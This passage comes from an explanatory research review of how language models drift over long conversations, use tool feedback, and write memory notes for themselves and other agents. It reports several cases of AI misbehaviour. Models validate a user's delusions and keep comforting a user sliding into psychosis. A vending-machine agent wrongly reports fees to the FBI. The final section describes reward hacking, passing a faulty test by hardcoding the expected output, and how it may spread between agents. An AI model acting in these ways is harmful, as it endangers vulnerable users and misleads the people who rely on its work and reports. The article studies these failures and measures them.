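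They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model as the user. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end during help with programming and writing. All three models moved away from it, with all three simulated users, when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one conversation, a user increasingly believed they had discovered a theory of machine sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told them, "You're not losing touch with reality."

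Lu and colleagues conclude that where a model's reply falls on the axis depends most on the latest user message. That message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If a model mostly carried its character over from one reply to the next and each message pushed it further, we'd expect the message to predict the movement better than the position.

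In one of their cases, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the model moved far from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions about doing research as a hobby investor, and the model gradually moved back, even though its replies as the broker were still in the context. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the runs.

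But a message that pushes the model to admit its feelings often responds to something the model has just said. The message therefore carries information about the earlier reply, and a regression attributes the effects of both to the message. Separating these effects would require keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's replies.

Lu and colleagues come close to this with a method for preventing drift, *activation capping*. At several layers of the network, the software applies

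$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0),$$

where $h$ is the internal activity, $v$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position along it and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $v$ has length 1, the limit is 10 and the model is at 7, this adds three units of $v$ and brings it back to 10. At 12, nothing changes. On prompts that use a character to obtain harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability.

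The researchers also replayed the worrying conversations with the same user messages and the cap in place, and the models no longer encouraged the users' delusions or isolation. The users' messages therefore don't determine the outcome by themselves. The cap was active throughout, so it changed both the earlier replies and the way the model produced the latest one. The replay doesn't separate these two effects, but lifting the cap for only the final reply would. None of the three models had reasoning switched on, and none was a frontier model when the paper came out.

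### Two models and no user

Another way to study the user's influence is to have no user at all. Anthropic found in 2025 that when two copies of Claude talk freely, they tend towards lavish gratitude and then increasingly abstract spiritual language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. (An *attractor* is a state that a system approaches from many starting points.)

This also happens in models other than Claude. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages. They tested six models from six companies, and several reached the same state. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that such conversations settle into patterns of internal activity that differ from model to model. Length alone can't explain these differences, because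 the same length would have to push different models in different directions.

The drift is sometimes for the better. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models harmful scientific requests after the conversations and found that the models responded safely more often than before. Responses were safest after conversations that had reached the blissful state.

Conversations between different models often end in repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of models started from 50 different sentences, and 35 of the conversations became repetitive within 25 turns. Once one model produced a bland phrase, the other copied it, and they kept exchanging it until the end. This resembles GPT-2's repetition loops, but with two speakers. A model can get stuck on a phrase that the other model wrote first, which suggests that the repeated text matters more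 than who wrote it.

The spiritual themes may not require a second speaker either. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models, each running alone, all claimed to have experiences when prompted to attend continually to their own processing. The paper compares this to the state that Anthropic observed. However, its prompts steered the models firmly towards the subject, while the two Claudes had only an open-ended instruction to talk.

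When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end of the axis by altering their internal activity, the models began to write mystical, poetic prose. Two copies talking without a task don't get the kind of message that kept models near the assistant end, such as a request for a checklist or a corrected spreadsheet, so they may drift away from it. This would be easy to check by measuring the models' positions on the axis during such a conversation.

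Conversations between two copies of a model show that drift doesn't require a human, but they don't isolate the effect of self-written text. The same network writes almost everything in the context, but each copy receives half of it marked as a user's messages. The partner still influences each copy, and it is unusually agreeable because it has the same habits. Length and the amount of self-written text also grow together, as they do in an ordinary chat, so their effects are hard to separate.

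### A user in growing distress

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) instead wrote all of the user's messages in advance. The 30 messages, one for each day of a month, come from a man who is tired, isolated and worried about online tracking. His questions are ordinary at first, but by the end he has psychotic beliefs that involve the chatbot. Fifteen models received the same messages in the same order, regardless of their replies.

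Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a scale from naive engagement to a firm clinical view, in which the model consistently treats the messages as signs of a mental health problem. The students agreed well on this scale. The researchers also counted the days on which a model advised the user to take a break from it or from chatbots in general.

| Models | First clinical view | Days with a firm clinical view | Days with advice to step away |
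|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | day 3 | 26 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | days 5 and 6 | 21 and 22 | 23 and 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | days 7 and 14 | 10 and 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | days 21 to 26 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | never | 0 | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 treated ambiguous worries as an illness too soon, before exploring them with the user. The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the crisis but kept presenting themselves as the user's helper. The four models in the last row also changed, but for the worse. As the month went on, they explained less and offered more emotional support, so they became closer companions to someone whose illness they never named.

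Since the messages were identical, the differences between rows must come from the models, but the timing shows the user's influence. Six of the 11 models that ever took a clinical view first did so between day 21 and day 26, and Claude Opus 4.1 switched almost overnight. Models from three companies changed course in the same week, most likely because the user's messages had become impossible to misread.

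The design can't show how much a model's replies in the first weeks influenced its replies in the last. A model that had reassured the user for 20 days had 20 reassuring replies in its context and may have continued because of them, or its training may have made it reassuring on each day separately. Each model also had only one conversation, and a second month with the same model might have gone differently, given how much Laban and Hayashi's results varied between runs of the same conversation. Sterna and colleagues cite an earlier study of five models by Nicholls and others, which found that accumulated context does change how models respond to delusions, but its script adapted to the models' replies, so the user's messages varied too.

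Because the script is fixed, the missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give Claude Sonnet 4.5 the first 20 messages with Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies in place of its own, then send the message for day 21. They could also do the reverse, giving Gemini Sonnet's replies. If Sonnet carried on encouraging the user, the cause would be the replies in the context, because the user's messages would be the same.

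## Whether tools and external feedback correct the model

In most of the conversations described so far, nothing in the context showed the model that an earlier answer was wrong. But when an agent runs a program that fails, an error message enters the context, however confident its earlier reasoning sounded. External feedback like this can lead the model to correct an error before later steps build on it. How much it helps depends on how many errors it reveals and how the model responds.

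### What a tool result adds

A model that rereads its own answer can do more computation but gets no new facts, whereas a tool result can contain facts that the model didn't write and couldn't choose. In the game with the prize and the frog, the contents of the opened box were evidence of where the prize was, but the model's choice of box was not.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct. A test passes every correct program and 20% of the faulty ones, so the probability that a program is correct after a pass is

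$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4\times 0.2}=88\%.$$

Suppose the model instead reviews its own programs, and approves 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the faulty ones. Its approval raises the probability that a program is correct only from 60% to 64%, because it also approves most of the faulty ones.

A model can't control the result of a test, but it often writes the test, which can then repeat the model's own mistake. If the model wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may write a calendar program that follows this rule and a test that expects 1900 to have 366 days. The program passes, although 1900 had 365. The interpreter's report is accurate external feedback, but only on whether the program meets the test's expectations.

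### The arithmetic of repair

Let $e$ be the probability of an error at each step, $c$ the share of errors that feedback reveals, and $r$ the share of those that the model then repairs. The error rate that remains is $e(1-cr)$. If one unrepaired error ruins the task, the number of steps that a model completes half the time is

$$t_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\big(1-e(1-cr)\big)}\approx\frac{0.69}{e(1-cr)}.$$

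With an error rate of 1% per step, this gives:

| Errors revealed | Revealed errors repaired | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 69 |
| 90% | half | 126 |
| 90% | all | 693 |
| 99% | all | 6,931 |

Catching and repairing 90% of errors makes the horizon ten times as long, and 99% makes it a hundred times as long. So very good feedback helps far more than fairly good feedback, but feedback that reveals errors helps little if the model can't repair them.

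Like LeCun's formula, this one assumes independent errors at a constant rate. It also assumes that each repair happens before the next step and that the check never rejects correct work. If the check instead rejects 5% of correct steps, and the model breaks one in ten of those while trying to fix them, the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, and the horizon falls from 693 steps to 116.

Errors that escape a check may also share a cause. For example, a misread requirement can affect every file in a project without causing any test to fail. The formula also treats a repaired error as if it had never happened, but the wrong text usually stays in the context, where it can cause self-conditioning.

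The timing of checks makes an even larger difference. Suppose a task has 690 steps, the same 1% error rate and a perfect check, but the agent can repair an error only by starting again. If the check comes only at the end, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so the agent needs some 700,000 steps on average. If there is a check after every 69 steps and the agent can return to the last good state, each block takes about two attempts, and the whole task takes about 1,380 steps. This works only if the agent can undo its steps, as it can with a program under version control but not with an email it has already sent. The same distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes appeared in the theory of imitation.

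### Self-correction in 2023 and 2024

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to give language models outside information. It has a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page. The researchers read a sample of failures on questions that require several facts. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could look things up. But reasoning errors made up a larger share of the failures with lookups (47%, compared with 16%), including runs in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

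Asking a model to check its work without outside information can make its answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer school maths problems, review its answers and revise them. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Accuracy fell without that help because of the false-alarm problem from the calculation above, in which a model that is right 95% of the time has many more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

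*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had models check their answers with a search engine or a Python interpreter, which improved question answering and maths. Without the tools, the same procedure brought little or no gain. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on self-correction and found no convincing case of success with feedback from a prompted model alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, and large-scale training could also make it work.

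Reasoning models support that last point. DeepSeek-R1 was rewarded during training when an automatic checker accepted its final answer, and it learned to write longer reasoning in which it re-examined earlier steps. Because the checker's feedback came during training, a reasoning model can often correct itself later without a checker. This helps with a sum or a proof, where more computation can reveal the mistake, but not with a delivery date that the model never saw. Reasoning models also still copy errors on hard problems, as the experiments with wrong drafts showed.

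### Repeating a call that already has an answer

Correct feedback in the context can also have no effect. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied *loops*, in which an agent makes the same tool call twice and gets the same result. In one of their examples, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, received the coordinates of one, and repeated the search without marking that server as visited, so the tool returned the same coordinates. A third search returned them again.

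The main agent, Qwen3-8B, worked on CodeGym, a collection of tasks that require many tool calls. It looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history in the context, and in 57.3% when the software summarised the history each time it exceeded 4,096 tokens. Missing records explain much of this increase. In 300 reconstructed histories, the agent repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the history included the record of that call, and in 48.8% when the researchers had deleted it.

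An agent that uses its feedback almost every time can still waste steps in many of its long runs. If that 3.3% chance of a repeat applied at every step, about a third of 12-step runs would contain at least one. This is close to the 29.0% with full history, where runs averaged 12 steps, though the comparison is rough because the 3.3% covers only the most recent call.

Chen and colleagues then tried a blocker that refuses any repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. The table shows how often the agent proposed a call it had already run, including calls the blocker refused.

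| Agent, with summarised history | Tasks with a proposed repeat | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8% | 15.00 | 25.1% |
| With blocker | 71.3% | 14.71 | 25.3% |
| After training | 13.6% | 4.67 | 25.9% |
| After training, with blocker | 13.7% | 4.84 | 27.7% |

The blocker prevented the repeated calls from running but hardly changed what the agent proposed next, whereas training did. For each run that contained a loop, the researchers trained the model to prefer the first later action that broke the loop over the repeated call. They didn't need to know which runs had succeeded. Training on pairs of random actions from the same runs didn't work, so the effect came from the labels rather than from extra training.

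The trained 8-billion-parameter model took a third as many steps but solved almost the same share of tasks. Most of the steps it dropped had therefore been useless, but they weren't the reason it failed the other tasks. In larger models, the same training raised success by about 7 percentage points. In all six models compared, runs with loops failed more often than runs without them, for example 48% against 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so we can't treat that gap as the effect of looping.

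Besides teaching the model to read its records, the training made it more reluctant to make the kind of call that had looped, even with no record of an earlier one. At 150 points where the original agent had looped, the researchers deleted the record of the earlier call, so neither model could see that it had already run. The original model repeated the call in 53.3% of samples and the trained one in 20.7%. The trained model was also less willing to retry a call that had returned something new before (36.1% of samples, compared with 51.7% for the original), although an agent waiting for a file to appear needs to make that kind of retry.

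### Judging the results of one's own search

An agent may also judge a result too favorably. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research agents, which search the web, read short extracts of the pages they find, and decide whether to open a page or search again. The study used 245 searches that returned clearly irrelevant extracts, so the right decision was always to search again. It presented each decision in two versions. In one, the context showed the model calling the search tool and receiving the extracts. In the other, the same extracts appeared as reference material from outside.

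Almost all the models did about 15 to 30% better when the search wasn't presented as their own. Zhang and colleagues call this *inertia bias*, the tendency to stand by an earlier choice whether or not it was right. It resembles the self-correction blind spot, but here the model is judging evidence it didn't write.

The comparison holds the evidence constant, which most studies of agents fail to do, but it doesn't quite isolate authorship. Qwen3-Max wrote the search queries, so most of the tested models had not written the query that the conversation attributed to them. The two versions also differed in format. After a search call, the usual next step in an agent's training data is to open a page, and GPT-4o tended to open pages whatever the context, so some of the gap may be habit. A third version that attributed the same call and result to another agent would show how much.

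To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues make the important judgements in a separate context. One module sees the task and the search results, but not the reasoning that led to the search. A second module checks the final answer one inference at a time, seeing only the premises of that inference. With GPT-4o on the 165 questions of GAIA, the complete system scored 61.8%. It scored 59.4% without the first module and 57.0% without the second. These differences of four and eight questions are suggestive at best.

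On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, GPT-4.1 scored 49.3% when an ordinary step-by-step review followed its solutions and 74.7% when the isolated check did. The prompt for solving the problems was the same in both cases. The isolated check has no access to the right answers, so a lack of new information can't be the whole reason self-correction fails. The other text in the context during the check also seems to matter.

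The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on this decision, giving most of the reward for choosing the right next action after a search. The trained model made nearly the same decisions whether or not the search was presented as its own. As with the loops, training reduced a fault that better feedback had not fixed.

### Removing the history and keeping the tool

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found models that gave too much weight to new results, unlike the agents in the studies above, which gave them too little. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemical and biological experiments in small batches and received the results after each batch. One task was to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature, using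 ten batches of five experiments. The results came from published data, so every choice had a real outcome.

The researchers estimated the models' beliefs about the best conditions from their reasoning and their choices. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change of mind. If it is 80% sure of something and expects to be 60% sure tomorrow, it should lower its estimate today. The models' beliefs, however, changed predictably. Strong beliefs tended to weaken and weak ones to strengthen as results came in, which is a sign of overreaction to new data. A model that relied too heavily on its prior knowledge would show the opposite pattern.

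The models also kept choosing experiments close to those already in the context. Their reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but a stronger stated intention to explore didn't lead to more unusual choices. Instructing them to explore had no measurable effect. A statistical tool that predicted the result of each possible experiment, with an estimate of uncertainty, partly corrected the problem.

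Then Akke and colleagues removed the list of past experiments from the agent's context but kept the tool. The tool still learned from every result, but the agent could access that information only through the tool's predictions. The agent explored about as widely as Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method designed to try uncertain options. The agent's stated intentions also matched its choices better.

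Removing the history helped the model find better experiments on some datasets and hurt on others, and seven datasets were too few to establish an overall difference. Staying near known good options is a sensible strategy when the best options lie close together.

Deleting the list removed both the agent's own choices and their results, as clearing the history did for the game-playing agents, so the experiment can't show that the agent was attached to its own choices in particular. Testing the agent with a list of the same length, but with experiments chosen by someone else, would separate the effect of having made the choices from the effect of seeing the results. The outcome still matters for agent design, because raw results can steer a model towards whatever happens to have been tested already, while the same results presented as predictions and uncertainties may not.

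### Long runs that collapse

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows what can happen when an agent misreads feedback and doesn't correct the mistake. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. These tasks are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result, about $2,218, but in some of its runs sales stopped and never resumed.

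In one run, the agent assumed that an order had arrived on the day it was due, then failed to stock the machine because the goods weren't there yet. It decided that the business had closed, which the simulation didn't allow for, and when the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. Each charge was accurate evidence that the business was still open, but the agent interpreted it as theft once it had written that the business was closed.

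Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these collapses and the point at which the context filled up, so running out of memory doesn't explain them. Newer models do much better. On a harder second version, which lasts a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,478 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,018 in February 2026. However, a final balance doesn't show whether an agent earned more because it recovered from misreadings, made fewer of them, or negotiated better prices.

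### What time horizons measure

METR, which evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% *time horizon* as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

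If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, a one-hour horizon would mean that it fails in 50% of hours, and a 12-hour horizon that it fails in about 6%. Despite any compounding of errors, agents now complete tasks many times longer than those they failed at in early 2025. This is strong evidence against the idea that generating text token by token sets a low limit on task length.

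However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The horizon therefore isn't a number of steps, and we can't put 12 hours into the formula for repair to calculate an error rate per step.

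METR's data also suggest that many failures don't come from random slips. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If failures struck at random at a constant rate per hour, GPT-5 should have succeeded six times out of six on at most 7% of these tasks, and failed six times out of six on at most 5%. The actual shares are far higher, so the outcome depended mostly on the task. (An error could still spread within a failed run, if the model makes the same early mistake every time.)

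Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. If the models had a fixed chance of error per minute of human work, a task 15 times as long would be much harder.

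The exact horizons are uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the growth rate is much better established than the horizons themselves.

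For external feedback, the choice of tasks matters more than these uncertainties. METR's main tasks are self-contained and have criteria that a program can check, so an agent can often find out whether its work is right by running it. Models do worse on tasks where this is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

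Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and notes that automatic checking also makes these subjects natural targets for reinforcement learning. A model might do well on them because it gets feedback while it works, or because it got so much in training, so its success doesn't show that agents need feedback to stay on course. Giving the same agent the same programming tasks with and without permission to run its code would help to distinguish between these explanations.

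Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons for real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. At 80% success, estimates extrapolated from that chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap should be large, because everyday work usually depends on knowledge of earlier projects and has no automatic test. But an 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a model that completed all the others would have no 80% horizon.

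## What happens when agents write notes to themselves and to each other

In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic started a livestream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a children's game in which the player explores towns and caves. A run took tens of thousands of actions, far more than the context could hold. The software therefore summarised earlier actions, and Claude kept notes in a file it could read and edit.

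*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) describes long loops in Claude's play. According to a commenter on the post, the first run ended with a file whose account of Claude's progress was almost entirely false, and Claude kept searching the southern wall of one city for a way on. In a later run, Claude knew that Route 4 led to the next city. Route 4 continues on both sides of a cave called Mt. Moon, and Claude concluded that it could avoid the cave. Each time it strayed inside and made progress, it deliberately lost a battle to return to the entrance, then went back to looking for a way around that didn't exist. It got through after about 69 hours, once a second copy of Claude reviewing its play pointed out the loop.

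Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* also reports that after a defeat sent Claude back to an earlier stop, it wrongly believed it had got through Mt. Moon and deleted its accurate directions for the cave.

### Memory that the agent wrote itself

Agents keep notes because a model's context is limited in length and its parameters normally stay fixed while it works. Without notes, an agent loses what it learned when a new session starts. The notes may be a summary that replaces old history, a file the agent edits, or a library of lessons that the scaffold searches before each task.

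When an agent opens its own notes file, the contents usually arrive as a tool result, the same place external feedback normally appears. But a note that there is no exit to the east reflects what the agent believed when it wrote the note. If there is an exit, rereading the file won't reveal it. The agent has therefore written more of its context than the markers between messages indicate.

One possible explanation for the Pokémon loops is teacher forcing. A model trained on correct worked solutions can rely on every line without being penalized, and it may then rely on its own notes in the same way. If so, reinforcement learning should help.

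This explanation fits worked solutions better than error-filled web text. Claude's behaviour also has simpler explanations. It was instructed to rely on its notes over its own knowledge of the game, and it often had nothing else to check them against. It also saw the screen poorly, so it had many chances to write false notes. Self-delusion would produce much the same behaviour, since a note reads like a report by someone who had checked. The livestream isn't enough to tell these causes apart, because nobody varied the training or the instructions while keeping the rest the same.

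### How later models played

Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, recognised buildings more reliably and made much better use of its notes. If it wrote down how to reach a place, it could usually go there again. But one false assumption in a note could still delay it for days. In a mansion full of switches and barriers, it kept writing down wrong conclusions about which switch did what, and took 112,000 reasoning steps to find the key. Opus 4.6, by contrast, deleted a useful note while tidying its memory. The note described what a floor switch looked like and had helped with later puzzles.

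Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see switches that earlier versions had missed, and it gave up failing plans sooner. The software had changed too, and Claude could now store screenshots. In one city it mistook the building that heals Pokémon for a shop and walked past it, then corrected itself using a screenshot. A screenshot is a memory that the agent chose to keep but didn't write, so it can contradict the agent's notes.

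A year earlier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, using software that gave it much more help. Nobody has run all these models through the whole game with the same software, so we can't say how much of the progress came from better models and how much from better tools.

### A lesson from one unlucky run

A note can mislead even when the agent saw everything correctly, because a single result may be due to luck. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of how often each tool has worked. In one recorded case, a bad note led to a bad decision.

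The task is to run a backup with one of two tools. According to the log, the first tool succeeded in 309 of its last 365 runs (85%) and the second in 196 of 365 (54%), and failures are independent one-off events. In a scripted run, an agent sensibly picks the first tool, which then fails.

Qwen 3.8 Max then read the record of that run and wrote a lesson for future runs: if one backup tool fails, try the other immediately in the same run. For the next scheduled backup, a fresh session of Qwen received the lesson, the full log and the news of the last failure. The advice was reasonable within a run, but Qwen applied it to the start of a new one. It chose the second tool because "the stored guidance says to fall back", which lowered the chance of success from 85% to 54%. With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, it chose the first tool and explained correctly that the failure didn't change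 the odds.

The experiment ends with that choice, but a working agent would go on to write another lesson. More than half the time, its record would show that it had switched tools and succeeded. It might then write that switching works, and this second lesson would seem to confirm the first, even though the first had caused the switch.

Nakayashiki ran the tasks on 11 models, and each model read the lessons it had written itself. The instructions for writing them came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that uses one prompt after a success and another after a failure. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

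| Note in memory | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Lesson from a successful run with the better tool | 0.4% |
| Lesson from the failed run | 11.6% |
| Same, with a reminder to judge the decision and not the result | 7.5% |
| Same, with one neutral prompt that allows "no change needed" | 3.1% |
| Bare instruction to use the worse tool | 17.6% |

The models varied widely around this average. With a lesson from the failed run, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Opus wrote in one of its lessons that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

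Not every switch was clearly a mistake, either. In half of the tasks, the log didn't show whether failures were independent, so a cautious operator might suspect that the tool had broken. The lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 18 percentage points in those tasks and by 4 in the others.

The lesson had almost no effect when the model read it after a report that the better tool had just succeeded (0.2%). It worked only alongside a report of failure, so reading about the failure twice might have been enough without the advice. A note that recorded the failure but gave no advice would test this. The experiment also can't show whether models trust their own lessons more than those written by others, because every model read only its own. But it does show that resisting a bare command doesn't reliably predict resisting a self-written lesson. Kimi K3 never obeyed the instruction to use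 the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it 4 times in 1,024, but their own lessons led them to use that tool 12.5% and 10.5% of the time, respectively.

In another part of the experiment, which bears on the imagined second note, the scripted agent used the worse tool and got lucky. Models given lessons from those runs chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for models given an irrelevant note. With the log available, the models went back to the better tool, so a bad choice usually wouldn't have led to more bad choices here. But the scripted agent gave no reason for choosing the worse tool, whereas a real agent would cite its earlier note. Few agents also have a log of several hundred runs to consult.

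The two changes to the writing prompt may keep a model from learning from a failure that means the tool is broken. The experiment didn't test this, because every failure in it happened by chance.

Nakayashiki also cites related work from 2026. Asadolahi and others found that when agents score their own stored episodes, they overrate wrong ones and then reuse them. Dixit and others found that an agent's reflections on its past attempts can repeat themselves and reinforce false beliefs.

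### Reusing a faulty rule and writing it again

Deleting a false note may not remove the error. Suppose an agent that does household chores is asked to heat an egg, and its notes include a rule to search every cupboard before going to the microwave. It follows the rule and heats the egg, but wastes ten steps. Even if its owner then deletes the rule, the record of the successful run still includes the cupboard search, and the agent may write the same rule again when it summarises that record.

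Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish this from ordinary reuse, in which the agent retrieves the old rule itself. They call the rewriting of an error from records that it shaped *error reproduction*. The probability that one round of rule-writing produces and stores such a rule is

$$q\,\alpha\,\eta .$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the records include a run made with a faulty rule in the context, $\alpha$ is the probability that the new rule is then faulty, and $\eta$ is the probability that the software stores it. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the result is 18%. Deleting the old rule doesn't immediately change any of the three, because the records stay. Screening new rules lowers $\eta$, and leaving out the affected records lowers $q$. The formula doesn't imply that errors multiply, which would require at least that $\alpha$ be higher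 than the rate of faulty rules among those with no faulty ancestor.

Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory. The first stores only records of past runs and their outcomes, the second only rules and summaries, and the third both. The fourth, their own *Anti-Persistence*, stores the records but writes fresh guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. Before each task, it looks up what worked on similar ones and either shows the records directly or has the model turn them into action patterns, a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. They tested each kind on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments in a text world. On each benchmark, the agent made 500 practice attempts over ten rounds, often at tasks it had already tried, then faced new tasks with its memory frozen. The table averages results from three open models, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next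 and Gemma 4 31B.

| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Rules only | 73.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% |
| Records and rules | 70.2% | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| Records only | 74.0% | 48.0% | 38.5% |
| Records and temporary guidance | 82.7% | 51.2% | 45.8% |

Stored rules did worse than plain records in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but better than no memory in all nine, so the paper's title overstates its result.

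The design in the bottom row is also the only one that allows a choice of how to use its records, so that row doesn't isolate the benefit of discarding guidance. A separate test kept the rest of the design the same but stored the guidance. This lowered success in all four combinations tested, by 3 to 7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next and by 12 to 28 points for Llama 4 Scout. On ALFWorld, Llama dropped from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its score with no memory.

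Good rules can help a lot. On 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. GPT-5.5 wrote both sets, so this doesn't test self-written text. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 check each new rule before storage raised the rules-only agent from 38.7% to 46.0%. But rules that are better than no guidance can still be worse than guidance written for the task at hand. Adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence cut its score from 56% to 44%.

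The evidence that errors in stored rules pass to later rules is weaker than the evidence that stored rules can hurt performance. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. However, agents retrieve rules about difficult chores when they are doing those chores, and a rule and its descendant probably cover similar tasks. Both could therefore be flagged because the tasks are hard, even if no error passed between them. Researchers could test this directly by planting a rule they know is false, deleting it after a few runs, and counting how often the agent writes it again.

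### Text from other agents

In a team, one agent's notes become another agent's context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether reward hacking spreads this way. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test. For example, if a test required an addition program to return 5 for 2 + 2, a correct program would fail, but one written to return 5 for that case alone could pass. The instructions forbade this workaround and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

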